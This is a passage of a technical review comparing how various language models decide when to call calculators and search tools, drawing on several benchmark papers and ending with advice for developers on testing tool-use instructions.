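| GPT-OSS-120B | 66 / 64 / 65 (31% calls) | 90 / 100 / 100 (61%) | 11 / 100 / 99 (97%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62 / 57 / 61 (63%) | 42 / 100 / 100 (97%) | 1 / 100 / 100 (100%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 60 / 56 / 59 (56%) | 78 / 100 / 100 (100%) | 0 / 95 / 95 (100%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59 / 55 / 56 (94%) | 42 / 100 / 100 (100%) | 1 / 100 / 100 (100%) |
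| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 52 / 28 / 51 (5%) | 31 / 29 / 29 (11%) | 0 / 66 / 35 (56%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18 / 2 / 2 (97%) | 17 / 0 / 0 (100%) | 0 / 0 / 0 (100%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 / 75 / 73 (29%) | 99 / 100 / 100 (66%) | 81 / 100 / 100 (100%) |

On pure multiplication, five of the seven models get nearly everything right with the calculator. They also call it on most problems, including many they could have solved alone. GPT-OSS-120B called the calculator on 61% of the chained products but needed it for about 10%. The extra calls added almost no overhead and did not lower its score, so calling the calculator whenever it is available is sensible for this kind of problem.

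Requiring a calculator call lowered the scores of all six open-weight models on GSM-Hard. Four of them lost 2 to 5 points, and some of the smaller drops could be noise, but Llama-3.2-3B lost 16 points and Mistral lost 24. On GSM-Hard, a model has to work out what to calculate before it can write an expression. A required call may make it commit to an expression too early instead of working through the problem in steps. Gemma called the calculator on 94% of the problems, although this turned a wrong answer into a right one on only about 8%.

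### Errors in using the calculator

A wrong answer after a call can come from a badly written expression, an expression that doesn't match the problem, or a failure to use the result. The paper doesn't count these separately, but in the two multiplication tasks the question already contains the expression, so the model only has to copy it. Llama-3.2-3B still got nothing right with the calculator, and on chained multiplication it turned 166 correct answers into wrong ones. Poor reasoning about the problem can't explain this, so either the model's calls were faulty or it failed to carry the result into its answer.

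The test procedure may explain part of Mistral's 24-point drop. The paper says that in compulsory runs, if the model doesn't request the tool, the harness calls it anyway and passes it the original question. Unlike a search engine, a calculator generally can't handle a whole question. Mistral rarely chose to call the calculator on GSM-Hard, so this fallback could have lowered its score if it also applied to the calculator runs.

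Mistral also chose poorly when to use the calculator on large-digit squaring. The calculator would have corrected 656 of its answers, and Mistral called it for 351 of those, or 54%. It called the calculator for 59% of the other problems, so like Llama-3.2-3B in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, it called slightly less often where a call would have helped. Another passage in the paper puts the number of corrected answers at one, but Mistral's score of 66% when it had to use the calculator supports 656.

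Llama-3.2-3B, which appears in both papers, called the calculator on 28% of the 4,000 problems from Cheng and colleagues and on 97% to 100% of the problems in *To Call or Not to Call*. The problems, the prompts and the software around the model all differed between the papers. A call rate therefore describes a model in a particular setup, and a finding that this model "underuses" calculators in one study doesn't show how it will behave in another.

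### Evidence from larger models

GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is the newest model in any of these tests. It solved 99% of the chained multiplications without a calculator, although many of them have a load well above 100 if Balter and Jerzak's measure is extended to chains. The load at which accuracy collapses therefore varies between models. Like smaller models, GPT-5.5 also made unneeded calls. It called the calculator on 66% of the chained multiplications and 29% of the word problems, although a call would have corrected its answer on only about 4% of the word problems.

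GPT-5.5's reported score of 81% on large-digit squaring without the calculator is doubtful because it contradicts another figure in the same results. According to those results, the best policy in hindsight would call the calculator on 100% of these problems. That policy calls the calculator only where it improves the answer, so if GPT-5.5 were right 81% of the time alone, the policy would call it on at most 19% of the problems.

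The limit on reply length also affects the unaided scores. *To Call or Not to Call* capped each reply at 512 tokens. Squaring a 22-digit number by long multiplication produces 22 intermediate rows of about 22 digits, or nearly 500 digits before the final addition. A model that uses one token per digit would run out of space. The near-zero scores on this task therefore reflect what models can do in a short reply, and a model with more room for its working might need the calculator less often.

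The other evidence from large commercial models comes from Bie and colleagues, who tested a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. It usually added the numbers with a short Python script. It was far more accurate than the models without a tool, but it sometimes made errors because it answered without running code or copied the result incorrectly.

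## What models do with factual questions when search is offered

A model can work out the answer to an unfamiliar multiplication problem, but not the birthplace of someone it has never read about. Search is also less dependable than a calculator. It may return pages about the wrong subject or pages that repeat a common error, so a tester who asks factual questions has to doubt both the model's memory and the search results. Many search services also charge for each query.

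### Four small models on TruthfulQA

On TruthfulQA, the four small models that Cheng and colleagues tested made search choices that disagreed with their ten-run labels on 30.8% to 41.8% of the 817 questions. The other figures below follow from the paper's counts:

| Model | Searched when needed | Searched when not needed | Mismatch, own choices | Mismatch, never searching | Mismatch, always searching |
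|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 18% | 31.1% | 26.3% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40% | 34% | 41.8% | 31.3% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 21% | 30.8% | 27.9% | 72.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26% | 17% | 32.8% | 27.2% | 72.8% |

All four models would have had a lower mismatch rate if they had never searched. On arithmetic, this was true of three of them.

Even so, all four models searched more often when they needed to than when they didn't, so their choices were better than random. If a missed search is twice as bad as an unneeded one, each model does better by choosing when to search than by always searching or never searching. If a missed search is four times as bad, all four do best by always searching.

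How a model uses one tool also doesn't predict how it uses another. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 45% of the problems it could solve alone, but on TruthfulQA it didn't search for 146 of the 215 questions where it needed to. Qwen3-4B did the opposite, mostly missing needed calls on arithmetic and mostly making unneeded ones on TruthfulQA.

### False beliefs and missing knowledge

TruthfulQA's questions target common misconceptions, so it is an odd test of whether a model knows when to look something up. A model that has learned from its training text that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis may say so on all ten runs, and the rule then marks search as needed. But the training text includes plenty about knuckles, and nothing in the question suggests a gap in the model's knowledge. A person with the same false belief wouldn't look it up either. A search might not help, since some of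 the pages it returns could repeat the misconception. If the model doesn't search, the mismatch rate counts a missed call whether or not searching would have helped.

Fixed false beliefs can't account for all the questions marked as needing search, though. Five runs are enough to mark a question that a model always gets wrong, yet more than a quarter of the questions marked with fifteen runs are not marked with five. The models must usually have answered those questions correctly. TruthfulQA covers both false beliefs and shaky knowledge, but few of the obscure facts that people most often use a search engine to find.

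### Obscure subjects

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested models on obscure facts in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, by inserting names from the Wikidata database into templates such as "In what city was [name] born?" They measured a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Across ten models, accuracy rose with popularity for almost every type of question. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got about 15% right, and the far larger GPT-3 got only 19%. Larger models had mostly learned more about well-known subjects.

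The researchers then added one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph to each question. This corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of the questions but made a correct answer wrong on 10%. The difference was largely due to the quality of the retrieved text, since the paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the corrected cases and 14% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong. The researchers then retrieved text only when a subject's page views fell below a threshold, set separately for each type of question. The best version of this method reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points higher than any method without such a rule.

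These accuracy figures are too old to describe current models, but the templates show why obscurity is hard to detect. Questions about the birthplaces of a famous painter and a forgotten one are identical except for the name. The multiplication 867 × 671 visibly has more digits than 8 × 6, but a name's spelling gives little indication of how often it appeared in the training text. Mallen and colleagues' rule worked because software looked up the page views. Without that figure, a model has to use its own weights to estimate how much information they contain about the name. Cheng and colleagues likewise suggest that the wording of factual questions gives few clues to their difficulty. This may be why the need for a tool was harder to detect from their models' hidden states on TruthfulQA than on arithmetic.

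A subject's popularity also only partly predicts whether a model can answer correctly from memory. Models in the 2022 study often correctly named an obscure subject's country, probably by guessing from the subject's name. A model may also answer many questions about a famous footballer correctly but none about the footballer's father.

### How a familiar name can lead to a confident error

Some models represent internally whether a name is familiar. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identifies directions in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that respond to known or unknown names. A direction here is a pattern of activity that researchers can strengthen or remove. Strengthening the direction for unknown names made the chat version refuse almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Removing that direction made refusals much rarer. Strengthening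 the direction for known names reduced refusals slightly and, in one example, made the model invent an answer.

Lindsey and colleagues described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress this default. When the model recognises a name but lacks the particular fact, these features still suppress the refusal. The model then guesses, and the guess can read just like a fact it has learned.

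An unfamiliar name doesn't always produce a refusal either. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) examines questions such as "Capital of Norlandia?", where the country is made up. One direction in the model's activations separated invented names from real ones, but it lowered the scores of the tokens that begin a refusal. The model instead gave about 99% probability to "Nor", the start of the invented name. The rest of the activation, which mostly copied the name, was about twelve times as large as the part that detected the invention.

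These experiments measured refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about search. If recognising a name also makes a model less likely to search, that would explain some missed searches. The model would answer the question about the footballer's father from memory because it recognises the footballer's name, even if it doesn't know the answer.

### Seven models with a search engine

*To Call or Not to Call* compares answers with and without search for seven models on three sets of questions:

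- Entity is the set of 500 names and terms from real ChatGPT conversations. Nearly half of them (238) have no Wikipedia page.
- InVivoQuery has 500 questions from the same source, such as "how does walmart 401k match work". Half of them had triggered a web search in the original conversation.
- BFCL has 314 short questions with one reference answer each, such as "Which is the NFL team based in Dallas?"

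InVivoQuery uses the same scoring as Entity, and the BFCL score is the share of correct answers. As in the calculator table, each cell gives the score without the tool, the score when the model must use it, the score when the model can choose, and then the call rate.

| Model | Entity | InVivoQuery | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 / 0.76 / 0.72 (30%) | 0.53 / 0.45 / 0.57 (38%) | 0.38 / 0.76 / 0.76 (100%) |
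| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 / 0.81 / 0.80 (56%) | 0.64 / 0.64 / 0.64 (39%) | 0.20 / 0.62 / 0.62 (100%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68 / 0.82 / 0.82 (95%) | 0.54 / 0.61 / 0.61 (67%) | 0.31 / 0.74 / 0.74 (100%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 / 0.80 / 0.80 (92%) | 0.54 / 0.63 / 0.62 (58%) | 0.44 / 0.69 / 0.69 (100%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 / 0.83 / 0.70 (0%) | 0.56 / 0.60 / 0.56 (44%) | 0.30 / 0.69 / 0.69 (80%) |
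| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 / 0.70 / 0.70 (100%) | 0.53 / 0.54 / 0.55 (64%) | 0.17 / 0.65 / 0.65 (100%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 / 0.86 / 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 / 0.87 / 0.87 (32%) | 0.65 / 0.57 / 0.66 (49%) |

On the same 500 names, Mistral never searched and Llama-3.2-3B always did. Not searching lowered Mistral's accuracy by 0.13 points. Mistral did search on 80% of the BFCL questions, and the difference may be partly due to wording. The Entity prompt is worded "could you tell me what you know about" the name, which sounds like a request for an answer from memory, while BFCL questions look more like search queries. Five models searched on essentially all of the BFCL questions, which raised their scores by 0.25 or more.

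GPT-OSS-120B's results on InVivoQuery are the clearest case in the table of a model gaining from being selective about search. It scored 0.53 without search, 0.45 when it had to search, and 0.57 when it could choose.

GPT-5.5 knows more than the others, so search can help it less. On the Entity questions it scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it always searched, and 0.85 when it chose when to search, which it did on 32% of the questions. With the best choices in hindsight, it would have searched on 39% of the questions and scored 0.94. These figures imply that always searching raised the average by 0.09 by improving some answers and lowered it by 0.08 by making others worse. Some of the gains and losses are due to chance, since GPT-5.5's answers varied between runs. But letting it choose when to search improved its score no more than searching on randomly chosen questions would have.

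On BFCL, compulsory search lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.65 to 0.57. It changed 11% of the answers from wrong to right and 19% from right to wrong. Poor search results, random variation or an answer key older than the search results could explain the drop. The test may also understate what search can do, because the tool returned at most five results, each with only a title, link and short snippet. On the Entity questions, the researchers got similar results with three other search services.

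### Questions with no answer to find

When a question can't be answered, the right response is to say so or to ask for more detail. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested how search affects models' responses to such questions. Its benchmark has nearly 1,200 questions, about half of them unanswerable, with the two halves matched by topic and length.

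| Problem | Unanswerable | Similar but answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows yet | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Where was the last world cup held? |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger give birth to? |
| Missing context | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? |

Nine models answered the questions with and without a search tool. The tool covered a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025, and a model could use it up to ten times per question. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and its verdicts matched those of human graders 84% of the time. To compare costs, the researchers defined tokens per correctness:

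$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question $q$, the model generates $g_q$ tokens, reads $x_q$ tokens and runs $s_q$ searches. Declining to answer an unanswerable question counts as correct.

Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. Models rightly declined to answer 47.7% of the unanswerable questions with search, down from 54.7% without it, and TPC doubled from 382 to 765. Xie and colleagues describe the changes in accuracy as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, but these are relative figures, equivalent to 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

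One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for much of the drop in how often models declined to answer. Its rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5% with search, while the average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Even without search, models did badly on questions with missing context, declining only 27.7% of them. The benchmark may be too strict here, since many users who ask for the capital of Georgia would be happy with "Tbilisi".

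When o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, was allowed more searches, its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven. The cost kept rising up to the maximum of 19 searches. With more searches, the model also declined fewer of the unanswerable questions.

The claim that reasoning makes over-searching worse has weaker support. Moving o4-mini from low to high reasoning effort nearly tripled its TPC, from 517 to 1,492, but TPC counts reasoning tokens, so it would rise even if the model ran the same searches. The rate at which the model declined to answer fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, a difference of about seven questions. Adding search raised TPC by about 300 for o4-mini and about 650 for GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't produce long reasoning. The highest TPC, about 38,900, came from o4-mini-deep-research, a system built to run many searches.

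The quality of the search results strongly affected TPC. For six of the models, the researchers replaced Wikipedia with C5, a noisier collection of web pages that excludes Wikipedia. Average TPC rose to 3.6 times its value with Wikipedia, although accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 1.3 points. Live web search had the highest rate of correct answers (72.3%) but the lowest rate of declining to answer (46.5%).

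One reason may be that people seldom publish pages saying that something is unknown. Models declined to answer about 90% of the time or more when all the relevant documents they retrieved suggested that a question was unanswerable, and less than 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. For unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved suggested that there was no answer. These comparisons are between different questions, and some may be easier to recognise as unanswerable. A more direct test added ten documents per question to the collection, each suggesting that the question was unanswerable. The rate of declining rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because many of the new documents ranked too low for the models to see them.

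Earlier questions in a conversation also affected whether the model tried to answer. GPT-4o-mini was given up to eight other questions before the one that was scored. It was more likely to attempt an unanswerable question if the earlier ones were answerable. After a run of unanswerable questions, its rate of declining to answer stayed level or rose slightly. TPC increased with the length of the conversation in both cases, but part of that increase comes from processing a longer history.

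### Answers that change with time

A question whose answer changes with time can be as hard to recognise as one about an obscure subject. BFCL includes both the question about the richest billionaire in China and "What is the birthplace of Usher?" Both are short and in the present tense, but only the first answer may change from year to year. Words such as "latest" or "today" mark a question as time-sensitive, but many such questions don't contain them.

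Information about famous people and companies changes quickly, so a model's knowledge may go out of date fastest on the subjects it knows best. A model following a rule to skip search for popular subjects would answer the question about the billionaire from memory, and a mechanism that responds to familiar names could have the same effect.

A model needs some idea of how old its knowledge is to recognise that an answer may have changed. In *To Call or Not to Call*, a sample prompt for GPT-OSS-120B gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2024 and a current date of March 2026. From these dates, the model could infer that a ranking of billionaires may be out of date. The sample prompts for Gemma contain no date. Both models searched on essentially every BFCL question, so it is impossible to tell from their results whether the dates helped.

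Benchmarks can miss this problem if their questions are mostly about stable facts. When Xie and colleagues replaced the 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018, accuracy on answerable questions fell by only 0.3 points, so few of their questions can have depended on events between those years. One that does is "Where was the last world cup held?" The answer key says Qatar, which hosted in 2022. Since the 2026 tournament in North America, a model would be marked right for repeating its old training data and wrong for finding the correct answer on the live web.

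## How instructions to use or avoid tools change the decision

A developer whose model calls tools too often can try adding a one-sentence instruction to the prompt. This takes little effort and doesn't require access to the model's weights. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* tests how well it works by giving six models the same tasks under five different instructions.

### Eighteen environments and five instructions

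When2Tool, the benchmark in that paper, has 18 environments, each with its own tasks and tools. The environments cover three reasons why a model might need a tool:

| Reason | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| The calculation may be too large | 20 + 20 | Multiply an 11-digit number by a 12-digit one |
| The model may not know the fact | The capital of France | The year of the Accord of Velmorath, an invented treaty |
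| The procedure may be too long to follow reliably | The output of `print(2+3)` | The output of a program that loops 20 times |

Fifteen environments contain a total of 2,250 single-question test tasks, split equally between easy, medium and hard. The other three contain a total of 450 chained tasks, each with three steps, where each step after the first needs the previous step's result. The models are four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion. Without tools, they solved an average of 69% of the easy tasks, 54% of the medium ones and 16% of the hard ones.

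The five instructions run from compulsion to prohibition:

- **Mandatory:** tool use is mandatory.
- **None:** the prompt sets no requirement.
- **Necessary:** use tools "only if necessary".
- **Sparing:** tools are expensive, so "use sparingly".
- **Forbidden:** "do not use any tools".

With no instruction, the models called tools heavily. The paper presents Qwen3-1.7B's 864 calls on the 750 easy single questions as overuse, but this model solved only 37% of the questions without tools, so it needed many of those calls. Llama-3.3-70B is a better example of overuse. It solved 75% of the questions without tools and still made 1,482 calls, or about two per question. Only 50 of the 750 questions come from an environment that requires two calls, a search and then a request for the full document.

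### What each instruction did

The table shows how three of the instructions changed the results on single questions, compared with no instruction and averaged over the six models. Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Instruction | Calls per task | Accuracy, all tasks | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | −0.06 | −1.0 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Sparing | −0.46 | −8.4 | −6.3 | −11.1 |
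| Forbidden | −0.71 | −28.7 | −18.1 | −41.4 |

Instructing models to call a tool "only if necessary" barely changed their behaviour on average. Qwen3-4B lost the most accuracy, making 13% fewer calls and scoring 3.5 points lower. The phrase doesn't indicate which tasks a model would get wrong without a tool, so a model that predicts this poorly can follow the instruction and still call tools at the wrong times.

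Telling models not to use tools reduced calls but didn't stop them. The six models averaged 1.30 calls per task with no instruction and about 0.59 when told not to use any tools. Qwen3-32B followed the instruction better than most, but it still made 451 calls on the 2,250 tasks. A developer who needs to guarantee that a model makes no calls should use the `none` setting or remove the tools.

Making tools mandatory could add few calls for models that already called tools on most tasks. For Qwen3-32B, the total number of calls rose from 2,404 to 2,559.

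The average for "use sparingly" hides a sharp split between models:

| Model | Calls per task, no instruction | Calls per task, sparing | Accuracy, no instruction | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.20 | about 0.7 | 88.2% | −18.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.22 | 89.2% | −18.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.98 | 0.45 | 93.7% | −16.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.07 | 0.85 | 94.1% | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.65 | 1.27 | 79.5% | +2.0 |
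| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.95 | 1.52 | 83.1% | +1.1 |

Three models lost 16 to 19 points and the other three lost almost nothing or improved slightly, so the average loss of 8.4 points isn't close to any model's result.

Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell by only 0.2 points even on hard tasks. It still made about one and a half calls per task under the instruction, so it may have dropped repeated calls on tasks where one was enough, rather than skipping tools only on tasks that didn't need them. The same could be true of Llama-3.1-8B. When2Tool reports the number of calls, not the number of tasks with at least one call, so its totals don't show which explanation is right. There is stronger evidence that Qwen3-32B cut calls according to need, because it made 0.38 fewer calls per easy task but only about 0.08 fewer per hard task.

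### The accuracy cost of a saved call

To compare instructions that save different numbers of calls, the paper divides the change in accuracy by the number of calls saved per task:

$$\text{cost per saved call} = \frac{\Delta \text{Acc}}{-\Delta \text{TC}}$$

Here $\Delta\text{Acc}$ is the change in accuracy in percentage points and $\Delta\text{TC}$ is the change in tool calls per task. For example, "use sparingly" lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on hard tasks by 27.3 points and its calls by 0.47 per task. Dividing −27.3 by 0.47 gives about −58. Over 100 hard tasks, the model made 47 fewer calls and got about 27 more answers wrong. On easy tasks, the same instruction lowered its accuracy by 8.8 points and its calls by 0.59 per task, which gives about −15.

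On average, the instruction "use sparingly" removed 0.55 calls per easy task and 0.35 per hard task, so the models cut more calls where they needed the tools less. The paper's conclusion that discouraging tools reduces calls indiscriminately is therefore a little too strong. The instruction does more harm on hard tasks largely because a model that skips a call there will probably fail.

Under greedy decoding, the model calls a tool when the tool token's logit is higher than that of the best alternative. An instruction that lowers the gap between the two logits might remove calls the model needs and keep ones it doesn't. Suppose the gap is 3 for 21 + 59 and 1 for a long chain of one-digit numbers, because the chain looks easy. If an instruction lowers both gaps by 2, the model still calls the calculator for the simple sum but answers the chain directly. The instruction would remove only unneeded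 calls if it lowered the gap mainly on questions the model can answer alone. This is only a possible explanation, because When2Tool doesn't measure these gaps.

The ratio is unreliable when an instruction saves very few calls. On hard tasks, "only if necessary" has a ratio of −44, worse than the −32 for "use sparingly", although it lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points. The ratio is large because the instruction saved only 0.04 calls per task, so a small random change in accuracy or in the number of calls saved would alter it greatly.

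An instruction to use tools less is worthwhile when the accuracy lost per saved call, written as a fraction, is below $c/L$, where $c$ is again the cost of a call and $L$ the loss from a wrong answer. Under "use sparingly", that fraction over all single questions is 0.31 for Qwen3-14B and 0.04 for Qwen3-32B. If a call costs one cent and a wrong answer costs ten cents, $c/L$ is 0.10, so the instruction is worthwhile for Qwen3-32B but not for Qwen3-14B. If a wrong answer costs a dollar, $c/L$ is 0.01, and the instruction isn't worthwhile for either model.

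These figures also depend on the mix of tasks. A third of When2Tool's single questions are hard, while a product might receive very few hard ones. Even on easy tasks, though, Qwen3-14B lost 8.8 points, which is plausible because it could solve only 78% of them without tools.

### The same instruction on other tasks

On the 450 chained tasks, some of these effects reversed. Each cell gives accuracy and the total number of calls.

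| Instruction | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 28.8% / 1,438 | 76.1% / 2,002 | 77.8% / 1,243 |
| None | 21.2% / 1,180 | 82.1% / 1,719 | 62.4% / 985 |
| Necessary | 23.3% / 1,230 | 84.3% / 1,390 | 60.9% / 793 |
| Sparing | 41.3% / 397 | 83.6% / 83 | 67.6% / 347 |
| Forbidden | 26.7% / 108 | 75.9% / 13 | 36.7% / 385 |

The instruction "use sparingly" lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 18.5 points on single questions. On chained tasks, the model almost stopped calling tools, making only 13 calls, and its accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 75.9%, so it evidently didn't need tools for most of these tasks. Qwen3-1.7B nearly doubled its accuracy with a third as many calls, possibly because it handled long sequences of calls badly.

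Llama-3.3-70B had the opposite problem and called tools too rarely. With no instruction, it made only 985 calls across the 450 tasks, while using a tool at every step would take at least 1,350. Making tools mandatory raised its accuracy by 15 points. The number of calls doesn't determine the score, however. When tools were forbidden, the model made about as many calls as when it was told to use them sparingly, but it got barely half as many tasks right.

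The researchers also gave Qwen3-4B a search tool and questions from six existing benchmarks. On 250 questions from Natural Questions, which are mostly simple and factual, the instruction "use sparingly" increased searches from 263 to 353 and lowered accuracy from 44.8% to 42.0%. On 250 from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two pages, making search mandatory reduced searches from 802 to 367 without changing accuracy. Perhaps the model took one search as enough to meet the requirement and then answered. Both instructions had the opposite of their intended effect on search counts, and the changes were large, though the samples were small.

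The same instruction can reduce tool calls on one set of tasks and increase them on another, even with the same model, so its effect is hard to predict from its wording.

### Telling the model to reason about need first

Another approach is to tell the model to reason about whether it can solve the task alone before it acts. The researchers combined this with each of the five instructions. The table shows its effect on single questions when the prompt sets no other requirement:

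| Model | Calls, without and with reasoning | Accuracy, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,709 → 1,923 | 88.2% → 84.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,118 → 1,024 | 89.2% → 83.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,211 → 1,589 | 93.7% → 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,708 → 2 | 79.5% → 31.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,377 → 0 | 83.1% → 47.9% |

The three Qwen models in the table lost far fewer points per saved call with reasoning first than with "use sparingly". With reasoning first, Qwen3-14B made 28% fewer calls and lost 1.7 points, or about 6 points per saved call, compared with 31 under "use sparingly". *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* reports that adding the reasoning step to "use sparingly" also reduced this model's loss per saved call, from 15 points to 7 on easy tasks and from 58 to 35 on hard ones. These figures leave out the extra tokens used for reasoning.

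With this method, the two Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but never, or almost never, produced a call that the harness could run. Both had made thousands of valid calls without the reasoning step, so they could produce the format. The failure seems to come either from the switch between written reasoning and a call or from how the harness read the combined reply.

Llama-3.3-70B's scores fit this explanation. With the reasoning step, it made no valid calls under any of the five instructions, but its accuracy was 42.4% when tools were mandatory and 54.8% when they were forbidden. The ban probably helped because the model then answered instead of announcing a call it never made. A tester who only counted calls would think the model had stopped overusing tools, but reading a few replies would reveal the failure.

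### Asking the model whether it needs a tool

When Cheng and colleagues asked their models whether they needed a tool, the yes-or-no replies tracked real need poorly, as described earlier. The models then answered the original request, and their actions show how the question affected their behaviour. In the table, "contradicted" is the share of questions on which the model's action didn't match its own yes or no, and "changed" is the share on which it acted differently than under the ordinary prompt.

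| Model | Arithmetic: contradicted | Arithmetic: changed | TruthfulQA: contradicted | TruthfulQA: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 49% | 13% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4% | 30% | 36% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 18% | 0% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20% | 29% | 10% | 27% |

When asked whether it needed a tool for arithmetic, Qwen3-8B followed its own answer 98% of the time, but it reversed nearly half of the decisions it would have made without the question. Cheng and colleagues suggest that once the yes or no is in the context, the model tends to stay consistent with it. So when a model acts in line with its stated need, this may only show that the statement influenced the action.

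Llama-3.1-8B is the extreme case. It answered "no" for every TruthfulQA question and so never searched, whereas under the ordinary prompt it had searched on 220 of the 817 questions, 98 of which required a search. Its mismatch rate would still have improved slightly, to 27.9%, the rate for never searching.

The format of the question also affects how accurately a model judges whether a query needs a tool. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* compared five formats. Llama-3-8B was right 72% of the time when instructed to answer "Yes" or "No" and then explain briefly, and 63% when instructed to give only the word. When the prompt reversed the options to "No" or "Yes", with no explanation, accuracy fell to 50% because the model classified every query as needing a tool. Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict gave 62%, partly because some verdicts contradicted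 the reasoning. Mistral-7B's accuracy varied much less, from 70% to 74% across the four formats it followed.

The same paper also added four typical reasons for using tools and five worked examples to the question. This raised GPT-4-turbo's accuracy on MetaTool from 61.3% to 84.4%. The model's abilities hadn't changed, so the test partly measures whether the model knows the labellers' criteria. One of the examples in the printed prompt could mislead the model, because it labels a question about the current weather in London as not needing a tool.

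A model's self-assessment can still help decide when to call a tool. In a test on Qwen3-4B, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* asked the model whether it could solve each task without tools, and used the probability of "No" as a score rather than the one-word answer itself. Software compared the score with a cutoff, then opened the reply with a sentence saying either that the model could answer directly or that it needed a tool. (The paper's main method, Probe&Prefill, uses the same sentences but chooses between them based on the model's hidden states.) At one cutoff, this gave 85.5% accuracy with 0.62 calls per task, compared with 85.7% and 0.82 calls for the "only if necessary" instruction. Asking for a confidence score from 0 to 100 gave less control over tool use, because the model gave so many tasks the same score that three of the five cutoffs produced identical results.

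Evaluators who ask a model whether it needs a tool should ask in a separate conversation, so that its reply can't affect whether it calls the tool. They should also vary the order of the answer options and report the result as the model's stated need. To find out when a model calls tools in a product, a tester has to give it the product's own prompt and count the calls.

### What developers advise

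Model developers give different advice about tool use. *OpenAI Publishes Official Prompt Guidance for GPT-5.4*, a news item, quotes a rule that tells the model "do not stop early" when another tool call is likely to materially improve the result. *Anthropic explicitly recommends reducing imperative enforcement language for newer models* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice on avoiding unneeded calls in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Prompts written to make older models use tools more "may now overtrigger" tools in these models, which respond more strongly to the system prompt. Anthropic recommends that developers "dial back any aggressive language", such as capitalised commands that the model must use a tool.

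These two pieces of advice can both be right. A rule against stopping early suits long tasks on which a model makes too few tool calls, as Llama-3.3-70B did on the chained tasks. Softer wording suits a model that already calls tools too often. When2Tool supports the idea that the same sentence affects different models differently, but it tested no Claude or GPT models and no capitalised commands.

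The quoted advice comes without call rates or scores. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.1 says that small changes to a prompt "often produce large gains", and bases its recommendations on work with partners and internal testing that outsiders can't check. Anthropic says a short instruction raises the success rate of parallel tool use in its Claude 4 models to about 100%, but that figure concerns whether a model makes several calls at once, not whether the calls are needed.

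OpenAI also advises developers to check for conflicting instructions, which are easy to overlook when several people edit a prompt. For example, a prompt may include one instruction to verify every figure with the calculator and another to keep tool use to a minimum. The model's behaviour then depends on how it resolves the conflict. A developer who only adds instructions may never find the one causing the problem.

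### Choosing and testing an instruction

A developer can settle most of these uncertainties with a modest test on the actual model and tools:

1. **Collect questions from the product and label them for this model.** Run each question several times without the tool. Keep one group that the model reliably gets right and another that it often gets wrong, and check that the tool helps with the second group. Labels based on how hard a question looks won't do, since Qwen3-1.7B failed most of When2Tool's easy tasks.
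2. **Measure behaviour with no instruction.** For each group, record accuracy, total calls and the share of questions with at least one valid call. Also count replies that announce a call but don't make one. If the model repeats calls on the same question, the instruction should address repetition. If it calls on questions it can answer, the instruction should address need.
3. **Write a few candidates.** Include a mild one, a strong one and one that asks the model to reason first. Add one that names the kinds of question for which the tool is meant, an approach that the next section covers. Remove any older line that conflicts with them. If the aim is to ban or compel calls, use the `tool_choice` setting where the model supports it.
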